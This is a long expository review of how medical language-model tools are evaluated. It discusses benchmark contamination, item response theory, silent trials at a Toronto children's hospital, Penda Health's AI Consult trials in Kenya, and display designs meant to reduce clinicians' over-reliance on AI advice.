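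## Testing models on unseen cases, in hospitals and with clinicians

A hospital cannot tell from a good benchmark score whether the model was trained on the questions, whether it will work well for local patients, or what staff will do with its answers. Each of these questions needs a different test. It makes sense to run the least expensive tests first, since a model that fails on written questions should not be tested further.

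| Test | What goes in | What it measures | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better benchmark | Hidden, new or altered questions | The model's accuracy on its own | Memorised answers, reliance on answer choices | Local patients, users |
| Local validation | The hospital's past records | Accuracy on its own kind of patient | Distribution shift | Recent changes, faults in live data |
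| Silent trial | Live patients' data | Accuracy in real time, unseen by staff | Faults in live data | How staff react |
| Trial with clinicians | Clinicians with and without the tool | Final decisions, patients' health | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Rare harms |
| Monitoring | Everyday use | Use, errors and changes over time | Decline after launch | Errors nobody notices |

### Questions the model has not seen

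The simplest remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret. The benchmark's owner runs each model and publishes only the score. But outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes, and the owner has to limit attempts because a developer who submits many versions may get a top score by luck. To test a commercial model, the owner also has to send every question to the developer's servers.

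*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests date cutoffs and canary strings for public benchmarks. A canary string is a unique run of characters in a benchmark's files that developers can search for to keep those files out of training data. It works only if developers look for it and nobody has copied the questions without it.

Renewing the questions, as LiveMedBench does, relies less on developers' goodwill, but a new edition may be harder than the last. Keeping some secret questions from one edition to the next would help to show whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a weaker model.

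Altered questions can expose a model that has learned an answer without the reasoning behind it. In the vignette about the vomiting baby, changing "never green" to "green" makes twisted bowel the urgent concern, so a model that still answers "pyloric stenosis" may be reciting a memorized answer. Changing the boy's name should not change the answer. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) cites a test of 51 models in which altering a programming benchmark lowered scores by 39% on average, though some of the altered problems may have been harder. In medicine, a clinician has to confirm the right answer to every altered question, which limits how many a benchmark can include.

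Removing the answer choices, as *From Small to Large* did, is cheap, but a fair version needs questions written to stand alone.

Reporting results by age group requires many more questions. If a model gets about 75% right, a margin of error of ±3 percentage points requires roughly 800 questions per group. Seven age groups would need 5,600, but PediatricsMQA has about 3,400 text questions in total.

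### Checking the benchmark itself

Chen and colleagues also built MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria for judging medical benchmarks. It covers five phases of making and maintaining a benchmark: design (12 criteria), data (11), technical method (8), validity (6), and documentation and upkeep (9). The criteria include whether medical experts took part, whether the makers dealt with contamination, whether the test covers uncertainty, and whether scores correlate with real clinical performance. A benchmark gets zero, one or two points on each criterion.

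Of the 56 benchmarks assessed, 49 did nothing about contamination, 50 did not test whether small changes to the input alter a model's answers, and 51 did not test how models handle uncertainty. Only 21 used highly realistic clinical scenarios, and 45 had no clear maintenance plan.

These counts are more useful than the total scores, because a citation guideline can earn the same two points as evidence that scores track clinical performance. A benchmark can therefore make up for poor validity with good documentation. Rubric-graded benchmarks have the same weakness when they add up points. A language model drafted the MedCheck scores before three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics reviewed them, and the drafts could have anchored their judgement. The reviewers used only public materials, so a benchmark would have lost points if its makers had checked for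 contamination but not published that they did.

### Weighing questions by what they reveal

An ordinary score counts every question equally. Item response theory, long used in educational testing, estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, applied it to 71 language models. In their formula, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

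P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's ability in the topic, on a scale where the average model scores 0.
- b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of getting it right.
- a is the question's discrimination, or how steeply that chance rises with ability.

Two invented questions show the effect.

| Chance of a right answer | Easy question (a = 1, b = −2) | Hard question (a = 2, b = 1) |
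|---|---|---|
| Average model (θ = 0) | 88% | 12% |
| Strong model (θ = 1) | 95% | 50% |

The strong model leads by 7 points on the easy question and 38 on the hard one, so the hard question separates them much better. Luo and colleagues write that right answers to hard, highly discriminating questions count for more. But when all models answer the same questions, this formula weights right answers by discrimination (a) alone. Difficulty (b) matters when models have answered different questions, because it puts their results on a common scale, which would help with a benchmark that changes every year. Under the formula, a weak model's chance of a right answer can also fall towards zero, although blind guessing among four options would get 25%.

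Luo and colleagues began with 1,100 multiple-choice questions, 100 in each of 11 topics. They dropped those that did not fit with the rest of their topic, leaving 645. This probably removes many questions with a wrong answer key, since strong models tend to "fail" them, but it can also remove sound questions that test something unusual. Only 31 of the 100 questions on communication skills remained.

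To check the method, they estimated a and b from 57 models and then predicted how the other 14 would answer questions that had not been used to estimate their ability. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time, but always predicting a correct answer would be right as often as the models themselves are, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. The resulting ranking agreed with outside evaluations slightly better than a ranking by plain accuracy did. On a set of medical safety questions, for example, Kendall's tau was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for plain accuracy, with only 14 models to compare. Item response theory seems more useful for choosing questions than for reordering the models. It also doesn't correct for contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers will appear more able.

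The formula also doesn't establish that θ is medical ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis on general benchmarks, Kearns (2025) found that abilities estimated from many scores are often proxies for model size. That fits Kim and Yoon's finding that a school mathematics test predicted clinical performance almost as well as MedQA. Kearns's method accounts for size separately, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than an existing method that estimates abilities from benchmark scores rather than size.

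### Local validation

The next step is to run the model on the hospital's own past cases, where the outcome is known. The test should use the same model version and language that staff will use.

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, a language spoken by tens of millions of people in West Africa. Two Hausa speakers graded the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models that can run offline averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The sixth, a leading commercial model accessed through Google's Gemini service, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa.

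The test included only 128 answers, and the graders often disagreed about which ones were harmful. But both graders found the large gap between the small models and the commercial one. A clinic planning to run a small model in Hausa would have learned little from that model's English score or from the commercial model's results in Hausa.

### The silent trial in Toronto

Past records have usually had some cleaning, and live data may arrive in a different form. A silent trial tests for this by running the model on current patients without showing staff the output. The best-known silent trial involved babies and tested an image model, not an LLM.

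Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. It often resolves on its own, but some babies have an obstruction that needs surgery. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model predicts from an ultrasound scan which kidneys will need surgery. Good predictions could spare many babies repeated scans and invasive tests.

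The researchers had trained and tested the model on 1,643 kidney images from 294 children. From August to December 2020, they ran it on 523 new images while the clinical team treated the children as usual. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
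|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, random fifth | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, image format also fixed | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The team suspected the cause was a change in the patients, who were younger than before (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and more often had the obstruction on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

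The cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some of them unprocessed. Processing the new images in the same way helped only when the team also saved them as JPEGs. The two formats can look identical to a doctor, but the model presumably relied on traces left by JPEG compression.

The team measured the 0.85 after this repair on the same images they had used to find the fault, so it is not an independent result. They therefore retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 more images. The AUROC of 0.91 in that trial is much better evidence that the repair worked.

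The repaired model still raised many false alarms. The second trial had 75 images of obstructed kidneys and 636 of unobstructed ones, so at the rates in the table about four in five flags would have been wrong. The evidence on subgroups was also limited. The model caught every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six such images. Kwong and colleagues write that it cleared more than half of the unobstructed kidneys in every subgroup, but their results give 48% for babies whose left kidney was swollen.

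Staff would surely have noticed a tool that flagged every baby. A fall from 0.90 to 0.75 would be much harder to spot in a busy clinic, but a silent trial could reveal that too.

Silent testing works less well for a chatbot, because it depends on what the doctor types, and a doctor who can't see the answers has no reason to type anything. It suits LLM tools that read the patient's record automatically, but someone still has to decide what to do when the silent model detects a danger that staff have missed. That happened in Kenya, where a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a tool running silently had raised several urgent alerts.

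### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

That tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult sends the patient's notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

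In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the rest, the tool ran in the background without showing them its output. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares about 39,600 visits from the two groups, though its abstract gives 39,849. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The results below are for the main period, from March to mid-April.

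| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 13.9 |

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyze and report the results, and selected the physicians on the panel. The physicians did not know who had the tool, which offers some protection against bias, but an independent repeat would be more convincing.

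The figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, an outside commentary, warns that such high starting rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. The panel also saw only the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote down rather than what they did. Physicians who reviewed the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

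Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

The tool had a much smaller effect in its first month, when treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians and showed them how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. The larger effect therefore reflects the tool combined with this coaching and feedback.

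### The randomised trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* tested almost the same tool in a field trial without special incentives to use it. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of red alerts. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

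Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. In absolute terms, the result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

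The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, which would be a large effect for any tool. It found better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, which supports the earlier study on that point. But if more than half of visits contain a treatment error and only 2% end in treatment failure, most of those errors do no visible harm within two weeks, so reducing them may not make many patients better.

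The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found that, over time, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts on their first attempt, and any habits they learned could have lasted into the trial.

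Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his heart rate led the clinical officer to listen to his heart, and she said she would otherwise have sent him home. A specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. One story can't show how often this happens, but a missed heart defect might well cause no trouble for 14 days. Children under five made up 23% of the trial's patients, and the researchers found no evidence that the tool's effect varied with age.

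The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in designing, analysing or reporting the trial.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

A trial of clinicians using a tool measures their final decisions, and an acceptable average can hide both over-reliance and under-reliance. Researchers therefore need to judge independently whether each piece of advice is right, then count how often clinicians follow right and wrong advice. These two rates are q_r and q_w in the break-even formula.

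The randomised trial came close to this. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the clinician's decision to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The panel judged only 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate, so the unjustified decisions point mainly to under-reliance. If clinicians had followed half of those 42, the margin of error on that share would be about 15 percentage points either way, so even a trial of this size can't measure over-reliance precisely.

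Reviewing only red alerts also misses cases of false reassurance. In Korom and colleagues' study, the physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's final verdict on the treatment was green. In some of those visits, the clinician could not see the verdict. In the others, seeing it may have discouraged a second look, but neither study measured this effect.

The definition of harm also matters. When Penda's team audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult, it found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that physicians who reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be well below one in a thousand. The two teams must have used different standards, or the tool's advice must have changed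 in between.

### Monitoring after launch

In daily use, Penda mainly tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the tool's last rating of some part of the visit was still red. At first, this share was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so the alerts were changing little. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that one reason was that the system had slowed down under load and its advice often came too late. After repairs and coaching, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool.

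The measure is good at detecting when clinicians ignore a tool, but it can't detect over-reliance, because a clinician who follows a wrong red alert improves the figure. Ranking staff by it could even encourage them to give in to wrong alerts. The physicians' reviews suggest this is riskiest for alerts about tests. Treatment errors were twice as common in visits left in red as in those left in green, but errors in the choice of tests had no clear relation to the colour. Pressing clinicians to clear red alerts about tests might therefore achieve nothing.

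Staff report some serious cases but leave most errors unreported. Over ten weeks, Penda recorded 12 safety reports from the visits in the study, while the physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they reviewed. A hospital therefore also needs to review a random sample of visits, including those with no alert.

Garcia and colleagues, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, suggest using a second AI model to watch for changes in performance, since it can review far more cases than experts can. They warn that the second model also needs careful validation. At Penda, treatment errors fell by 21.5% with the tool according to GPT-4.1's ratings, but by 12.7% according to physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

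Use of a model can also decline over time. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot in one emergency department, reports a steady drop in use over four weeks, which a one-week trial would have missed.

### Reporting standards

Other hospitals can use these results only if they know exactly what the researchers tested. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, is a reporting guideline for studies of LLMs, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials of AI tools. Following a guideline doesn't fix a weak design, but it makes the weakness easier to see. The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI, and its report names the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, gives its settings, and links to the model's full instructions. By contrast, Kim and Yoon often had to guess which version of a commercial model a study had used.

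### When the model changes before the results arrive

A benchmark run can take hours, whereas the first silent trial in Toronto took five months. The Kenyan trial took longer. Its non-profit sponsor, PATH (2025), announced it in March 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. GPT-4o was already behind newer models when Korom and colleagues published in July 2025, and is now several generations old.

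The trial's enrolment and follow-up took about 14 weeks, and the analysis, writing and peer review took another ten months. Publishing before peer review would have saved some of that time. A larger trial would have taken longer. Outside statisticians estimated that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

Running the model cost about four cents per patient in the trial, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Those figures exclude the cost of building the tool, training the staff and checking the results.

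A hospital can't repeat a full trial for every new model, and it probably doesn't need to. AI Consult was designed so that Penda could replace GPT-4o with another model. After such a change, a hospital could rerun its local cases and a short silent trial within weeks. Findings about clinicians, such as how often they ignore a red alert or how much coaching they need, should stay valid longer. But a new model may make different mistakes, or explain them more persuasively, so the hospital would still have to recheck how often clinicians accept its wrong advice.

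## Working methods and displays meant to make clinicians check

A hospital whose clinicians accept too many wrong AI answers can wait for a better model or change how clinicians use the current one. Training alone may not be enough, since the physicians in Qazi's study were still misled by planted errors after 20 hours of it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts most other remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that show them how reliable the AI is. In the break-even formula, a good remedy lowers q_w, the rate at which clinicians accept wrong answers, much more than it lowers q_r, the rate at which they accept right ones. Many trials report only average accuracy, which can rise even if q_w doesn't fall.

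### Answering before or after the AI

A doctor who writes down her diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two, so she should be less likely to anchor on the AI's answer. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany typically described forming their own view first and then testing it with a language model. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

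*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared the two orders. The trial gave 70 US physicians the vignettes from Goh's trial and a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. One group of 27 saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the model, and could then revise. Both groups could see their own answers and the model's side by side, with the model's criticism of each diagnosis.

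Physicians who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%. Those who gave their own answer first averaged 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. The model alone averaged 87% (the 90% in the abstract appears to be the median). The three-point difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, since the trial had enough cases to detect only a difference of about ten points. But physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

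So having physicians answer first brought no benefit in this trial and may have done some harm. But the trial included no planted errors, and the model was better than the unaided physicians. Under those conditions, an order that makes physicians follow the model more will tend to raise their scores, though it could lower them with a weaker model. Everett and colleagues suspect that AI answers are more persuasive when physicians see them first, but did not measure this.

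They did find that the physicians' answers anchored the model, even though they had told it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. The model's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases where it had the physician's answers, compared with one of 29 matched cases where it didn't. The sample came from only two vignettes, but the result fits the later finding by Lopez and colleagues that clinicians' reasoning steers models. A physician who answers first and then pastes in her answer loses much of the second opinion she wanted. Software could avoid this by holding back her answer until the model has produced its own.

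Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Only one study tested the order of advice, and clinicians again did better when they saw the AI's advice before giving their own answer. Clinicians who commit to an answer first may stick with it whether it is right or wrong, as Küper's dermatologists seemed to.

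Some tools make suggestions throughout the consultation, which leaves the doctor little chance to commit to a diagnosis before seeing them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, some with such a tool and some without. They listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it.

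When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations. Doctors who couldn't see it made the same mistake on their own in 38.8%, so counting every match as over-reliance would have greatly exaggerated the problem. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. One of the paper's three authors works for the company that makes the tool.

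### Explanations and citations

An explanation is supposed to help a clinician reject a wrong answer by exposing the bad reasoning behind it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians. They used vignettes and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the image the model had responded to.

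Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations reduced this loss by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the AI's explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a highlighted patch shows only where the model responded, and the clinician still has to work out why. On a chest X-ray, for example, a patch over a rib also covers the lung behind it, so the model could have responded to either.

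Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. Of the 13 in Jackson's review that measured clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, but adding an image explanation raised it only to 88.5%, and that further rise could be due to chance.

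A language model's answer can come with a written explanation, which should be easier to check than a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment in which 101 US radiologists received 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

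| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Their figures don't support this very well, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. They followed right ones more often, and GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short answer remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for GPT-4's accuracy. It disappeared when they kept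 only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though this left out many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

The list of five diagnoses did badly, which is surprising because doctors write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. But GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, so the radiologists did not face the same errors in the two formats.

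Evidence on citations is less direct. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This suggests that a link to the exact sentence in a guideline would help more than a link to a 40-page document, though even the exact sentence would do little to show whether the advice fits the patient. A polished explanation may also increase over-reliance. *Who Does What?* cites a study in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers.

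### Forcing a pause

Cognitive forcing interrupts a clinician who would otherwise accept an answer without thinking. The software might delay the AI's answer or ask the clinician why that answer could be wrong.

The best-known experiment tested members of the public, not clinicians. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation in 199 people. Forcing reduced over-reliance, and it helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people less willing to accept correct predictions. People also tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

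Results on clinical decisions are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Doctors had also tried cognitive forcing before language models existed. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on preventing anchoring, cites a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues whose title reports the "ineffectiveness" of cognitive forcing against diagnostic biases.

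*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends a milder version, a "time-out" when the AI's output conflicts with what the clinician finds at the bedside. This would interrupt clinicians much less often, but it depends on someone noticing the conflict, and the boy's doctor didn't notice it.

### Showing uncertainty or withholding an answer

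If software marks the answers most likely to be wrong, clinicians can focus on checking those. This requires calibrated confidence, meaning that about 80% of answers marked "80% certain" are right. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that language models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right.

Qazi's team avoided this problem by having other models rate the answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six vignettes, three of which had planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the advice, averaged across three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the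 other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, about twice as much, though the two trials used different models.

This is the most promising result for any of these displays, and it comes from physicians using a fairly recent LLM. But the physicians with the traffic light had three extra models checking the advice, so they had more information as well as a better display. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors ChatGPT makes itself, since models trained on similar data probably share some mistakes. If the models shared a mistake, the light would be green, and the physician might check less than she would without it.

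The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score. The score may even have been a hindrance. Half of the vignettes came with flawed advice, and a high score would have made that advice look much safer than it was. A hospital that displays such a score would also be showing every user a figure that overfitting may have inflated.

Jackson's review includes two studies of displaying an AI's certainty. In one, the display improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not other clinicians. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When the display showed the AI's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of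 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. They may have gone straight to the doubtful areas or just checked less.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism in children correctly 62.5% of the time when an AI tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy. The tool's developers plan to display certainty cues but have not yet added them.

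The software could also withhold an answer when the model's confidence is low. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a strategy of this kind for reducing automation bias, but the clinical evidence is thin. By the break-even formula, withholding answers should help when the model's accuracy on the withheld cases is below the break-even point, which was 62.5% in the earlier example. Suppose the software withholds the model's 100 least certain answers out of 1,000, and 60 of them are right. With the same acceptance rates as before, clinicians lose about 11 corrections and avoid 12 harmful changes, a net gain of about one right answer. If only 30 of the 100 were right, the net gain would be about 16.

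Clinicians will probably also find those cases hard, so even a doubtful suggestion is more useful to them than the example assumes. A clinician who is used to warnings may also assume that all is well when the software shows nothing, so it should display a notice that it has no reliable answer.

### Alerts only for likely errors

An AI can run in the background and alert the clinician only when its answer differs from hers. In the same example, with a model that is 90% accurate and clinicians who are right 78% of the time unaided, the model would be right and the clinician wrong in 180 of 1,000 cases, and the reverse would happen in 60. Both would be wrong in another 40, which would trigger an alert only if their answers differed. The clinician would therefore get between 240 and 280 alerts, and at least 64% of them would offer the right answer. She could work without interruption on at least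 720 cases.

Penda's AI Consult comes closest to this in real clinics, but clinicians seldom followed its red alerts in full. *Who Does What?* warns of "alert fatigue", in which physicians see so many warnings that they start to dismiss them. A hospital can raise the threshold for showing a warning so that fewer appear, but then it will miss more errors.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a non-medical experiment, compared advice that was always visible with advice that appeared only on request or only when the AI disagreed with the user. Neither restriction significantly improved overall performance. People who requested advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. The same could easily happen with chatbots, since doctors usually open one because they don't know the answer.

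### Review by a supervising physician

Hospitals could also have a senior physician review work produced by the AI or by a junior doctor using it. Liu and colleagues describe a supervision method called DEFT-AI, in which trainees state their own reasoning before looking at the AI's recommendations. The supervisor can then see which ideas came from the trainee, which would not be clear from a finished note.

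The evidence for having a supervisor review the work is mostly indirect. If a junior doctor misses half of the AI's errors and a supervisor independently misses half of those, a quarter get through. But a supervisor who reads only the finished note isn't judging independently. She sees "reflux" before she has thought about the case, much like the physicians in Everett's trial who saw the AI's answer first, and the note may leave out the forceful vomiting. Reviewing the AI's draft alongside the nurse's note, or seeing the baby, would be a much better check.

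*From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that clinicians can meaningfully oversee AI output only if they have the knowledge to judge it, enough attention, the authority to overrule it and a real opportunity to step in. A consultant who signs 60 drafts at the end of a shift may well have the knowledge and authority but not the attention.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

One objection to all these measures is that checking every answer uses up the time the AI saves. The measured savings on diagnosis are small. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians in Goh's trial took 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could be chance. In Everett's trial, physicians took 57 seconds longer per case when they answered before seeing the AI's answer than when they saw it first, or 92 seconds longer when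 the researchers excluded those who had not followed the instructions. The 57-second difference could also be chance, but it is larger than the 46 seconds apparently saved in Goh's trial. The live tool in the Spanish simulation made consultations 10.7% longer.

This objection is strongest when speed is the only benefit. If an AI also improves decisions, as it did in Everett's trial, a hospital might accept a longer consultation, but the extra time can be hard to find. One study in Jackson's review found that time pressure worsened clinicians' diagnoses when they worked without AI but not when they used it, because they relied on it more under pressure. If the model is good enough, a rushed doctor may be right to check its answers less.

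Clinicians can also decide which answers to check based on risk. Suppose an AI answer saves three minutes and a full check takes ten. Checking every answer would add a net seven minutes per question, while checking one in ten would still save an average of two minutes. Clinicians would save time overall as long as they fully checked fewer than 30% of answers. They would reserve full checks for answers that are fairly likely to be wrong and could do serious harm, where a check has a reasonable chance of finding the error. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar approach for residents, who would decide whether to use AI based on the risk of the task and how well the model has been validated for it.

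Clinicians may misjudge the risk, as the boy's doctor did when she thought he had simple reflux. A hospital could instead set rules in advance, for example by requiring a full check of any advice about a baby under three months old. This rule would catch the boy's case without relying on the doctor to recognise the danger. It would also require full checks for many babies who do have simple reflux, so the hospital would have to limit the number of such rules.

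### Dividing the work

Another proposal is to give clinicians and AI different tasks instead of having both do the same task and comparing their answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that "AI treats the chart" while "humans treat the patient". One argument for this is that in Everett's trial, which used written cases, physicians with the AI did no better than the AI alone. They might have contributed more by gathering the facts that the cases already supplied, such as how a patient's abdomen feels.

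But if the AI handles the chart alone, nobody routinely catches errors like those in ChatEHR's summaries. A hospital would need evidence that the AI is reliable at each task it takes over, and an exam score would not provide it.

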